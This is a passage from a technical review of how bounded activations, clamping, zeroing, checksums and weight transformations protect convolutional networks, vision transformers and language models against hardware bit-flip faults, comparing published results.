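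| Dataset and protection | Mean IoU, no faults | Mean IoU, with faults | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, ReLU | 78.03% | 64.29% | 19.20% |
| GTA5, ReLU6 | 77.66% | 72.60% | 12.16% |
| GTA5, AMMS | 78.02% | 76.14% | 7.61% |
| GTA5, ReLUMax | 78.06% | 77.48% | 5.26% |
| Cityscapes, ReLU | 72.62% | 51.59% | 23.06% |
| Cityscapes, ReLU6 | 71.73% | 55.12% | 23.10% |
| Cityscapes, AMMS | 72.47% | 67.97% | 17.33% |
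| Cityscapes, ReLUMax | 72.53% | 70.07% | 13.00% |

AMMS, an earlier method, records the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each layer's activations after training. It sets values to zero when these statistics look wrong.

ReLUMax prevented 96% of the accuracy loss on GTA5 and 88% on Cityscapes. ReLU6 barely helped on Cityscapes and left the rate of critical errors unchanged. In the worst Cityscapes example, ReLU6 made the network label scattered patches of the image as people. AMMS and ReLUMax both use zeroing, so these results fit the earlier finding that clamping works poorly when many neighbouring values are wrong. They don't show that zeroing is the cause, because ReLUMax also fits its limit to each layer, and Iurada and colleagues did not test a version that clamps at M.

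Even with ReLUMax, 13% of the faults on real street scenes caused critical errors. The error patterns came from radiation experiments, but beam tests of ReLUMax itself were left to future work.

A threshold below the recorded maximum can protect a network better when faults are frequent, but it can reduce accuracy when they are rare. In *On the Fault Tolerance of Self-Supervised Training in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Milazzo, De Marco and colleagues (2024) simulated flips in the fixed-point weights and biases of ResNet-50. They zeroed activations above either the recorded maximum or a threshold found with Hoang and colleagues' search. The searched threshold did better on all five datasets at fault rates above 3 × 10^-7. On ImageNet, however, it significantly reduced accuracy at low fault rates and with no faults at all. Because the search averages over all fault rates, it can select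 a threshold that lowers accuracy in normal use but improves it at high fault rates.

### Five protections on five networks

Different teams test different networks with different faults, which makes their results hard to compare. A group at the Politecnico di Torino therefore tested five software protections under the same conditions. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*, included:

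- Adaptive Clipper, which clamps activations at the largest value recorded in each layer and then retrains the network.
- Ranger, without retraining.
- Swap ReLU6, which uses Cavagnero and colleagues' activation function and layer order but not their training with faults.
- A median filter, which replaces each value entering a layer with the middle one of three neighbours.
- Triplication, applied in software to every neuron's calculation.

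None of the five sets out-of-range activations to zero, so the comparison can't settle whether zeroing would have done better.

The experiments simulated errors in FP32 numbers with two models. The first flips one of the 13 highest bits of a weight, to represent a permanent memory fault. The second represents a faulty arithmetic unit. It divides a layer's output into tiles, as a GPU does when multiplying matrices, and flips a chosen bit in some of the neurons in some of the tiles. The researchers set both the share of tiles and the share of neurons within each of those tiles between 0.4% and 4%. This would affect at most 0.16% of neurons (4% of 4%), yet they label the highest rate 16%.

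The group's main result is that limits on activations were up to 58.23% more effective than other approaches. This figure is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of faults that left the output unchanged when LeNet-5 with Adaptive Clipper was tested with single weight flips. Almost all of the increase (55.78 points) came from faults that had altered the network's output without changing the predicted class. The share of faults that caused wrong predictions fell by about 2.5 points, from 3.31% to 0.85%.

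In each cell of the next table, the first number is the relative accuracy drop after a flip in the top exponent bit of a weight, and the second is the drop at the highest rate of neuron errors. A dash means the group did not run the test because training had failed.

| Network | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Ranger | Swap ReLU6 | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 39% / 28% | 10% / 7% | 11% / 7% | 22% / 15% | 18% / 8% |
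| MnasNet | 48% / 52% | 42% / 54% | 39% / 53% | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 17% / 24% | 7% / 17% | 17% / 20% | 11% / 39% | – |
| ResNet18 | 40% / 19% | 24% / 11% | 25% / 10% | 50% / 8% | 15% / 27% |
| SqueezeNet | 42% / 38% | 21% / 8% | 25% / 13% | 42% / 37% | – |

Two of the neuron-error figures for Adaptive Clipper are doubtful. For MobileNetV2, the article also gives an accuracy that implies a drop of 38%. For MnasNet, it describes a small improvement, but the table shows a small deterioration.

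Adaptive Clipper and Ranger were the most dependable protections overall, but not the best in every case. When bits were flipped in ResNet18's weights, the median filter reduced wrong predictions from 9.87% to 1.06%, while Adaptive Clipper and Ranger left them above 8%. Ranger also did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, as one would expect if clamping works better against single neuron faults than against corrupted weights.

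Some failures follow directly from the structure of the network:

- MobileNetV2 already uses ReLU6, so Ranger's limits added almost nothing. It was also the least vulnerable of the five networks to top-bit flips before any protection, although its other design differences could explain that.
- SqueezeNet has no batch normalisation, so Swap ReLU6 had nothing to swap and amounted to a ceiling of 6, which hardly helped.
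- MnasNet's intermediate values vary widely, and with Swap ReLU6 its accuracy fell from 83% to 70.3% or 35.4% (the article gives both).
- The median filter lowered the accuracy of MnasNet, MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet to between 35% and 62%. Esposito and colleagues blame convolutions that process channels in separate groups, which don't combine well with a filter that slides across channels.

Relative drop in accuracy can also make a protection look better than it is when the protection lowers fault-free accuracy. Swap ReLU6 reduced ResNet18's fault-free accuracy from 85.72% to 77.00%. Its relative drop from neuron errors was the smallest in that row of results, but the unprotected network still classified more images correctly under the same errors.

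The group estimated from counts of arithmetic operations that Adaptive Clipper added at most 3.52% to the running time and Ranger at most 7.54%. Triplication added about 200%. The group assumed that triplication was completely effective against single weight flips, but LeNet-5 still lost 23% of its accuracy with neuron errors.

### Networks split between a device and a server

Adaptive Clipper came from earlier work on split computing, in which a phone or drone runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. To save bandwidth, the device compresses its results before sending them, so an early error can affect much of what the server receives. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Split Computing Deep Neural Networks*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the weights on the device.

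In the object detector SSD300, Adaptive Clipper reduced the share of wrongly labelled boxes from 16.1% to 8.8% and the share of misplaced or misshapen boxes from 32.0% to 22.1%. In the image classifier MobileNetV3, Adaptive Clipper and Swap ReLU6 both did better overall than Ranger. Esposito and colleagues attribute this to retraining. They also tried limiting only the compressed data, by cutting off each channel's values below the 5th percentile and above the 95th. This needs just one operation per input, but it increased the share of faults covered in the classifier by only 1% to 3.2%.

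### Activation functions and pooling in LeNet-5

Pooling layers can also reduce errors. In *The Impact of Faults on DNNs*, Malekzadeh, Rohbani and colleagues compared this effect with that of a bounded activation function in LeNet-5. They simulated bit flips in FP32 weights and found that one flip in the top exponent bit could reduce accuracy from 99% to about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits.

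Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid lowered normal accuracy by about one percentage point. The team then flipped 20 exponent bits in one of the two convolutional layers and repeated this 100 times. The sigmoid network lost accuracy much less often than the ReLU network, even though its test was harder. Flips in the ReLU network could fall on any of the 32 bits, so on average fewer than one of the 20 hit a top exponent bit, compared with 2.5 in the sigmoid network.

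Replacing max-pooling with average pooling also made collapses less frequent, but a few runs still lost nearly all their accuracy. Averaging four values only divides an error by four, which makes no practical difference to an error of 10^37.

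## Range limits in transformers and language models

Most experiments on range limits used convolutional networks. Language models and many newer vision models are transformers, in which several layers have no activation function directly after them. Residual connections can carry errors from these layers to the output, bypassing the activation functions elsewhere in the network.

### Where a transformer limits errors

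A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a vector h, often with thousands of numbers, and updates this vector in a stack of blocks. Each block has two steps:

h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(norm(h))

In the attention step, linear layers (weighted sums without an activation function) turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point to get scores, which softmax converts into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The block then averages the values with these weights and passes the average through another linear layer, the output projection. The second step, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), usually widens the vector with one or two linear layers, applies an activation function, and narrows it again with a last linear layer, the down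 projection.

In attention, softmax limits the effect of errors in the queries and keys. An error of any finite size can change only how much weight each token gets, so the weighted average of the values stays within their range. Softmax does not limit errors in the values themselves in this way.

The usual activation functions in the MLP don't limit large positive numbers. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so an input of 10 gives almost exactly 10 and an input of 10^37 gives 10^37. SwiGLU combines two widened vectors, the gate g and the "up" vector u, into

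g · sigmoid(g) · u

Since u never passes through an activation function, even a bounded function of g would leave the product unbounded.

A bounded function inside the MLP would also miss errors in the down projection, which runs after it. Residual connections add the outputs of the down projection and the attention output projection directly to the hidden state h. Later blocks only add to h, so if a fault changes one of its numbers to 10,000, that number usually stays near 10,000 until the last block, whatever activation functions those blocks contain.

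### One huge value in a normalisation layer

The normalisation step, norm(h), is the main thing that limits such an error. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every number by the root mean square of the vector:

y_i = x_i / √((x₁² + ... + x_n²) / n)

The example below leaves out the learned scale factors that follow the normalisation. In it, a fault changes the third number in a vector of four from 1 to 10,000. In the last two rows, a limit of 5 is applied before the normalisation.

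| Case | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.5, -1, 1, -0.5 | 0.63, -1.26, 1.26, -0.63 |
| Fault | 0.5, -1, 10,000, -0.5 | 0.0001, -0.0002, 2, -0.0001 |
| Fault, clamping | 0.5, -1, 5, -0.5 | 0.19, -0.39, 1.94, -0.19 |
| Fault, zeroing | 0.5, -1, 0, -0.5 | 0.82, -1.63, 0, -0.82 |

RMSNorm reduces the huge value to 2, but it also shrinks the other three almost to zero, so the next layer loses most of the information in the vector. No output of RMSNorm can exceed √n in size, where n is the length of the vector. This limit is 2 here and 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. RMSNorm is therefore bounded, but unlike a bounded activation function, it spreads one neuron's error to all the others. The residual connection also carries the original huge value forward, so it reappears at every later normalisation.

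Clamping works better in a vector of realistic length than in this short one. If 4,096 numbers have a typical size of 1, one value of 10,000 shrinks the rest by a factor of about 156. If that value is clamped to 5, the rest shrink by less than 1%.

An error of 10^37 is even worse because its square is too large for FP32. The root mean square becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every finite number in the vector into 0. If the faulty value is infinite, the division gives NaN.

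Language models produce a few very large activations in normal use. Sun and colleagues plotted the activations in an early block of Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and most were close to 0, but a few from the down projection were in the thousands. A tight limit that sets such values to 0 could change the model's answer even without a fault.

### Which bits and layers matter most

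Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, from Microsoft (Phi), DeepSeek and Google (Gemma). They tried both neuron and weight faults, using FP16 numbers and 13 tests of reasoning, languages, mathematics and programming.

They also varied when the fault occurred. A model first processes the whole prompt and stores the keys and values, then produces the first token of its answer, then the rest one at a time. The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The last row comes from a separate comparison of layers in which the team held the bit position fixed, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

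| Fault during the first answer token | Phi | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.00% | 82.13% | 85.01% |
| Weight, random place | 83.11% | 81.79% | 84.46% |
| Neuron, random place | 79.35% | 77.75% | 81.30% |
| Neuron, down projection of the last block | 76.78% | 72.13% | 74.58% |

Nearly all the damage comes from flips in the top exponent bit (bit 14 in FP16). When neuron faults during prompt processing flipped that bit, Phi's BoolQ accuracy fell by 21.2 points to 62.79%. For the other bits, Huang and colleagues report accuracies between 80.46% and 92.89%, though the upper figure is well above the fault-free accuracy and may be a misprint. If only the top exponent bit did harm, random flips over all 16 bits would lower accuracy by a sixteenth of 21.2 points, or 1.33 points. The measured loss from random flips during prompt processing was 1.29 points.

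The same pattern appears at a lower level, in the GPU's instructions. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers of an NVIDIA A100, the small stores that hold an instruction's inputs, while it ran small versions of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3. In one case, flipping bit 30 changed a number from 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37, and the error spread through later multiplications to the answer. Flips in bit 30 silently changed the output in up to 24.2% of runs, while flips in the lower bits did so in less than 1%.

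These experiments also include errors that no range limit can catch. A single random flip caused a crash or a silent error in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. Crashes were common even after flips in low bits, because many registers hold memory addresses instead of activations. When Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors, 11% came from wrong addresses, which made the GPU read or write correct numbers in the wrong place.

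The final layer, which turns h into a score for every possible next token, was the most vulnerable. In the smaller Qwen3 model, over 18% of the errors that reached this layer's output changed the answer, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for attention and the MLP. As in an image classifier, nothing after this layer can correct its errors. Normalisation layers were the least vulnerable, generally below 2%.

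Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, attribute the worst errors to normalisation. This need not conflict with that last result, because Chai and colleagues measured errors in the output of normalisation layers, while Xie and colleagues studied large errors entering them. They injected errors into two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, running the matrix multiplications with 8-bit inputs and 32-bit integer results. The output projection and down projection were by far the most sensitive layers, and both feed into a normalisation layer through the residual connection. A single large error before normalisation distorted most of the vector after it, as in the worked example.

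Clamping may be a second reason. The software converts the results of some layers, such as the one that computes keys, back to 8 bits, which clamps them. Xie and colleagues saw the damage from high-bit flips level off in those layers. The results of the output projection stay in floating point, with no such limit, so their comparison of layers partly compares clamped values with unclamped ones.

Huang and colleagues attribute the down projection's sensitivity to its shape instead. They argue that a layer spreads an error out when it widens the vector and concentrates the error when it narrows the vector. The residual connection seems a simpler explanation, because it adds any error in the down projection's output directly to h, which carries the error to every later layer.

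The studies disagree about which blocks are most sensitive to errors. Huang and colleagues found that the last three or four were, Xie and colleagues found the earlier ones more vulnerable, and Chai and colleagues found peaks in different places for each model, including the first layer of Llama3.2-3B. The timing of the errors may explain part of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues injected errors while the model processed the prompt, when an early error can corrupt the stored keys and values in all the blocks above. Huang and colleagues made their comparison at the first answer token, when later blocks still have intact keys and values from the prompt. Protecting only the first or last few blocks would be risky until someone tests the effect of timing directly.

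### Limits for vision transformers

Ranger places its limits at activation functions and the steps after them, so it leaves most of a transformer's linear layers uncovered. In *Global Clipper*, Syed and colleagues also applied their zeroing rule to the linear layers inside the attention blocks. Restricting softmax's output instead would have harmed the model's accuracy.

These extra limits proved necessary when an error was injected into a linear layer of the object detector DINO-DETR, because limits at the activation functions alone could not bring the later values back to normal. In one example, a single bit flip in an attention layer made the detector report objects all over the image that weren't there, and the usual limits removed only some of them.

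Syed and colleagues then flipped single sign or exponent bits in FP32 numbers. With the extra limits, the share of images with faulty detections fell to nearly 0% for neuron faults and below about 3% for weight faults. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, weight faults lowered the detector's average precision from 86.9 to 81.6, and the limits restored it. Unlike Geissler and colleagues, they count every run that produces infinity or NaN as faulty, so replacing those values with 0 directly improves the score.

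Each attention block in these detectors has four linear layers. Limiting only the value and output projections, along with the activation functions, worked about as well as limiting all four. This fits the structure of attention, since softmax already limits the size of errors in the attention weights.

MaxiMals, another method for vision transformers, puts its limits mainly in the MLP. According to Sun and colleagues, it covers the output and down projections but not the values. It was the first of these methods to widen its recorded limits by a fixed factor so that unusual but correct activations would pass.

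Neither method transferred well to language models. Sun and colleagues flipped exponent bits in Llama2-7B while it solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. Ranger lowered the rate of wrong answers by 0.28 percentage points and MaxiMals by 1.71. Global Clipper lowered it the most, to 1.25%, so the unprotected rate must have been about 3% or more.

### Setting limits from the first token

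Sun and colleagues designed FT2 for language models because older methods leave important layers unprotected and need a long run on sample data to set the limits. Recording limits from a fifth of the training data took up to 217.5 hours on an A100. The data may also be unavailable, and data from another task is a poor substitute. When the team protected OPT-6.7B with limits from the wrong dataset, between 1% and 2% of its answers became wrong even without a bit flip, which is about as many as an unprotected model gets wrong when every run has a random bit flip.

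FT2 takes its limits from the answer in progress:

1. Before use, identify the critical layers from the model's structure. A linear layer is critical if its output reaches the next linear layer without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, such as the one in the attention scores.
2. While the model processes the prompt and produces the first token, record the smallest and largest output of each critical layer. Replace any NaN with 0.
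3. Double the recorded limits.
4. For every later token, clamp the outputs of the critical layers to these limits and replace NaN with 0.

If a layer's outputs range from -3 to 8 during the first token, its limits become -6 and 16. A later output of 12 passes unchanged, and a faulty 10,000 becomes 16.

Without the doubling, the recorded limits cut off correct activations in Qwen2-7B, so the protected model gave more wrong answers under faults than the unprotected one. Widening the limits by only a quarter sharply reduced the error rate. The exact factor mattered little, probably because a flip in the top exponent bit usually produces a value far beyond either limit.

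FT2 clamps out-of-range activations instead of zeroing them, because zeroing would destroy the very large activations that language models normally produce. Sun and colleagues add that the choice hardly matters in image networks, where extreme activations are rare. But in experiments comparing the two methods, zeroing did much better than clamping against weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

To find out which layers are critical, the team protected every linear layer of GPTJ-6B except one and injected faults into all of them, including the unprotected one. The model gave wrong answers in 0.29% to 0.38% of runs when the unprotected layer was the queries, the keys or the MLP's first layer, and in 0.75% to 1.82% when it was the values, the output projection or the down projection.

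The team partly attributes the difference to activation functions, which shrink faulty values from the MLP's first layer. GELU does this only for negative values, so it can't explain the whole difference. A more convincing part of the explanation is that many outputs of the less critical layers in OPT-6.7B have magnitudes between 1 and 2, so a flip in the top exponent bit usually turns them into NaN. FT2 can replace the NaN with 0, and the residual connection still carries the rest of h past the damaged step.

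For models with SwiGLU, the rule also marks the up projection as critical, which makes sense because no activation function follows it. But Huang and colleagues found that the combined gate and up projection was the most resilient part of Phi's last block. Protecting the up projection may be unnecessary in some models, though it adds little overhead.

Across seven language models, three datasets and three kinds of bit flip, FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. On Llama2-7B, the corruption rate was 0.19% with FT2 and 1.25% with Global Clipper. The FT2 team counted an answer as corrupted only if its meaning was wrong, while Chai and colleagues counted any changed token, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

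### The unprotected first token

All of these tests used neuron faults, because Sun and colleagues assumed error correction protects the memory. FT2 would probably do worse against a weight fault that is already present when the answer begins. The corrupted weight would also produce huge outputs during the first token, and FT2 would record them as normal. Limits recorded during an earlier, fault-free run don't have this weakness.

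No range limits apply while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating it took at most 8.33% of the running time in their examples, and because it's often an unimportant word such as "the". When they flipped bits only during this stage in OPT-6.7B and replaced NaN with 0, at most 0.41% of answers were wrong, compared with up to 8.56% when bits could flip at any time in an unprotected model.

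These arguments depend on the task. The models in the FT2 study generated 60 or 180 tokens per answer. In the multiple-choice tests of Huang and colleagues, the first token is the answer, and neuron faults did the most harm there. FT2 would add no range limits to a run that ends after one token. A run with a long prompt and a short answer would also spend a larger share of its time in the unprotected stage.

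Huang and colleagues propose a check in which the model produces the first token twice and starts again if the two copies differ. The check caught 82.20% of the harmful neuron faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Because the second attempt reuses the stored keys and values, the check can miss errors that corrupted them while the model processed the prompt.

### Checksums instead of limits

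A checksum can catch errors that stay within the normal range, because it tests whether the outputs have the correct sum. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, 2) for its first output and (3, 4) for its second, and its input is (5, 6). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums of the weights, 4 and 6, give the same total, since 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a bit flip changes 17 to 81, the outputs add up to 120, which is 64 too high, so the checksum detects the error even if 81 is a normal value for this layer.

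When a checksum detects an error, the system can repeat the calculation and recover the correct result, which neither clamping nor zeroing can do. But a checksum doesn't reveal a corrupted weight if the column sums are computed from the weights after the fault. Ordinary checksums also flag every mismatch, including the many that would not affect the answer.

ReaLM, a method by Xie and colleagues, tries to repeat a calculation only when its errors matter. A small circuit estimates how many large errors a multiplication contains and triggers a repeat if the number exceeds the layer's threshold, which the team set beforehand by injecting errors. In a simulated chip running at reduced voltage, the circuit added 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power.

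In the main result, errors at 0.72 volts raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 18.54 without ReaLM and by only 0.29 with it. ReaLM also used 23% less energy than earlier methods. These figures are for protecting the layer that computes keys, which tolerates errors well. The energy saving was only about 2% to 3% for the output and down projections, because their sensitivity to errors leaves little room to lower the voltage.

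Huang and colleagues tried checksums only on the layers that shorten the vector or keep its length, such as the output and down projections. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering about 31% of the multiplication work. The 31% comes from counting operations, so the actual delay could differ.

They also tried running Phi's down projections with 8-bit integers, which limit how large a result can become. BoolQ accuracy rose from 79.35% to 81.74% with neuron faults during the first token, but fell from 84.00% to 82.93% without faults. Since most runs have no fault, this change would usually make the model less accurate.

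FT2's range limits need only a few comparisons per value and can run on an ordinary GPU, but they leave moderate errors in place. ReaLM's checksums catch some of those errors but need their own circuit. Both studies assume that error correction keeps the weights intact, so neither shows how well its method would protect a model with corrupted weights.

### Errors during training

During training, softmax can hide an error that still does lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Errors in the values and the MLP caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but these mostly faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused only modest jumps but left the largest difference at the end of training. Softmax kept the resulting activations within their normal range, but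 the model had attended to the wrong tokens and learned from the result.

A limit on activations would therefore miss the errors with the most lasting effect. TrainSDC instead calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other layers, it checks whether h has grown unusually compared with its growth on the other GPUs working on the same model. When either check finds a problem, the system repeats the training step. The growth check caught 85% of the large disturbances in Llama 3.2-1B and 67% in Qwen3-0.6B, but far fewer when only ten numbers were wrong.

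Training also calculates gradients, the slopes that determine how each weight changes. Most gradients are so small that several of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these bits makes the gradient much larger. TrainSDC multiplies all gradients by 2^15 during the calculation, which changes many of these bits to 1, so a flip shrinks the gradient instead. It divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights.

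With 100,000 numbers corrupted at a time, unprotected training failed completely for both the Llama and Qwen models. With all three protections, the final loss was within 0.001 of the loss from fault-free training. The protections added 1.65% to the training time for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model.

### Training a model to expect zeros

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, combine error detection with a form of zeroing. They simulated a low-voltage chip that checks its arithmetic after every four multiplications and discards those four products if the check fails. A detected error of any size therefore removes only four terms from a weighted sum. The chip does not repeat the calculation, so the model has to tolerate the missing terms.

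McCourt and colleagues trained thousands of language models with such gaps, using up to about a billion parameters, and compared each one with a model trained and run without faults. If a faulty model with a billion parameters only matches a fault-free model with 600 million, its useful capacity is 60%. As the models grew, this share fell at first, then began to rise beyond a certain size. The team conjectures that it never drops to zero if the fault rate stays below some threshold, but their experiments are too small to confirm this. Training with faults also required more data to reach the same performance.

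Models trained without faults did badly, and at high enough fault rates, more training data could make them worse. McCourt and colleagues link this to a few very large weights and activations that ordinary language models depend on, which become more numerous with longer training. When errors are this frequent, limiting the size of each one isn't enough, because eventually a zero replaces one of the large numbers the model needs.

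## Limiting the stored numbers instead of the activations

A bounded activation function limits a neuron's output but leaves the corrupted weight unchanged. The main alternative is to limit the size of the weight before the network uses it, so that a smaller error reaches the activation function.

### Passing the weights through tanh

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, apply a saturating function g to the weights. A layer with activation function f then computes

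f(g(W) · x + b)

The network trains with g applied, so it learns weights that work after the transformation. Memory holds the original weights W, and the program applies g when it reads them. With tanh, a stored weight of 0.5 acts as 0.46. If its top exponent bit flips, the stored number becomes 1.7 × 10^38, but tanh returns 1, so the weight used in the calculation is off by only 0.54. Storing tanh(W) instead would not work, because a flip could make the stored value huge after tanh had already been applied.

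The claimed advantage over limiting activations is less computation at run time, because every input produces new activations to check while the weights stay the same. On CIFAR images, VGG16's second layer has 36,864 weights and 65,536 activations, so a thousand images would need 65.5 million activation checks but only 36,864 tanh calculations. This saving requires the chip to store the limited weights reliably between images. If it fetches the weights from faulty memory for every image, it has to apply tanh every time. In a fully connected layer, which has far more weights than outputs, that could take more computation than limiting the activations.

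Fuengfusin and Tamukoh flipped each weight bit with a probability of 10^-5. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 100 rounds of faults. Q2.5 is an 8-bit fixed-point format with a sign bit, two integer bits and five fraction bits. Softsign is x / (1 + |x|).

| Function on the weights | Ceiling ÷ slope at zero | FP32, no faults | FP32, faults | Q2.5, no faults | Q2.5, faults |
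|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.34% | 38.61% | 91.08% | 60.12% |
| Softsign | 1 | 92.50% | 90.64% | 91.21% | 89.68% |
| Tanh | 1 | 92.07% | 89.25% | 90.47% | 85.02% |
| Arctan | 1.57 | 92.56% | 83.45% | 90.38% | 85.19% |
| Tanh(0.5x) | 2 | 92.60% | 80.68% | 90.67% | 81.36% |

The second column is not in the paper, but it may explain the FP32 results. A flip in the top exponent bit sends a weight to the function's ceiling, while ordinary weights lie near zero, where the function multiplies them by its slope. The ratio of ceiling to slope therefore measures how far a corrupted weight stands out from the rest, if the stored weights are of similar size in each network. The two functions with the lowest ratio did best, and the one with the highest did worst. The same pattern holds for FP16 and CIFAR-100. Softsign did best in Q2.5, possibly because no stored number in that format exceeds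 4 in size, and at 4 softsign reaches only 0.8 while tanh is almost at 1.

Without faults, no function changed accuracy on either CIFAR dataset by more than 0.8 percentage points. For ImageNet, the researchers trained a pretrained ResNet18 for five more epochs with tanh applied to the weights. Its fault-free FP32 accuracy rose from 69.76% to 70.33%, though the extra training alone could explain the increase. With faults in FP32, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.10%, the level of random guessing, while the tanh version's fell to 67.26%. With faults in Q2.5, the original network reached 48.04% and the tanh version 62.58%.

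At a fault rate of 10^-4, none of the functions kept the CIFAR-10 network usable, and the ImageNet network lost more than half its accuracy. A ResNet18 filter in the last group of layers has 4,608 weights. About 4.5% of these filters contain a weight with a flipped top exponent bit at a fault rate of 10^-5, and about 37% do at 10^-4. Each flipped weight is limited to 1, which is still far above a typical weight.

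### Simpler limits on weights

*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) relies on trained weights rarely reaching a magnitude of 2. Clamping the few exceptions before storage makes the top exponent bit 0 in every weight, though it lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.55% to 56.50%. A program could then reset that bit to 0 whenever it reads a weight. This would exactly undo the worst flips, including those that produce NaN, which tanh passes on. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh did not compare their functions with this simpler rule, so it is unclear how much of their protection requires a special function and retraining.

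Another option is to keep weights small during training. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) does this for low-precision networks, for example by clipping every weight to between -0.1 and 0.1. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit to training, because a network limited to small weights has to use more of them to classify confidently, so each one matters less. Scaling the weights down isn't enough when the number format adapts to their range, because shrinking them all tenfold also shrinks the errors tenfold and the relative damage stays the same.

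### What integer formats already limit

Most integer networks follow a scheme from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. It represents a real number r by an integer q as

r = S · (q - Z)

where S is the scale and Z is the integer that stands for zero. Weights and activations have eight bits. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, a current version of the scheme, sets Z to 0 for weights and limits them to between -127 and 127. As in the earlier fixed-point example, flipping the top bit shifts a weight by 128 steps, which can do harm but can't produce infinity or NaN. In Ma and Bloom's 8-bit networks, the top two bits accounted for 87% of the damage when three neighbouring bits flipped together.

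Using fewer bits does not necessarily make a network safer, as *MCEL* (2026) points out. Over a fixed range, flipping the top bit moves a weight by half the range whether the format has eight bits or four. Bacellar and colleagues derive the variance of the error in a B-bit integer weight when each bit flips with probability p:

p(1 - p) · (4^B - 1) / 3

This measures the error in integer steps, which are larger when there are fewer bits, so it overstates the advantage of short formats. For a range of width R, the variance is p(1 - p) · R² · (1 - 4^(-B)) / 3, which is almost identical for four and eight bits. The large difference is between integers and floating point. In the team's experiments, networks with one-bit weights stayed usable up to a fault rate of about 10^-3, roughly 100 times the rate at which the floating-point networks collapsed.

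Biases are the main gap in this protection. Jacob and colleagues store them as 32-bit integers because each bias is added to many outputs, so a rounding error would shift all of them in the same direction. Suppose the weights have a scale of 0.01, and the inputs and outputs have a scale of 0.02. One step of the bias is then worth 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and an output stored as an integer from 0 to 255 can represent values up to 5.1. Flipping bit 10 of the bias from 0 to 1 adds 0.2, which may do little. The same flip adds 13.1 at bit 16 and about 215,000 at bit 30, and either drives the output to its maximum of 5.1.

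This explains why Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that damage in their quantised road-scene network levelled off above roughly bit 17. They also noticed that the upper 15 or 16 bits of many biases only repeat the sign. A program could detect a flip by comparing these bits with one another, without storing anything extra.

Bit flips hit the scale S less often than the weights, because a whole layer can share one scale. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and a 32-bit zero point make up eight millionths of the bits. But if S is a floating-point number, flipping its top exponent bit can multiply every weight in the layer by 2^128. A bounded activation function would limit the outputs, but most of them would still be wrong. Neither Ma and Bloom nor Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues flipped bits in the scales, so their results do not cover this failure.

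### What a bounded function adds to an integer network

The integer scheme already clips every layer's output to the eight-bit range, which is why Ranger gave no added protection against deliberate bit flips in quantised classifiers. Jacob and colleagues observe that training tends to use the whole range, so an activation function such as ReLU6 "no longer does anything".

Ma and Bloom's networks lacked this built-in limit because they kept activations in floating point, yet clipping still hardly helped them.

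An activation function that changes what the network learns may still add some protection even when the stored numbers are limited. In the quantised road-scene network, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured less damage per bit flip with the sigmoid than with ReLU. Nearly all of the damage came from flips in the 32-bit biases, so there is much less to prevent in a network with 8-bit biases, such as the digit classifier in which Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters.

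### Correcting the range in memory

RangeGuard, the alternative to clamping and zeroing that works in the memory controller, needs no retraining. *RangeGuard* describes the method in these steps:

1. When the controller writes a block of 256 bits, it gives every number a short label for its range. One version for BF16 has four ranges: magnitudes below 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and 8 or more.
2. It calculates 16 check bits from the labels, stores them beside the data and discards the labels.
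3. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again from the data, which may now contain errors, and uses the check bits to find and correct any wrong label.
4. It replaces a number whose label was wrong with a typical value from the correct range: 0.5, 2, 4 or 8.

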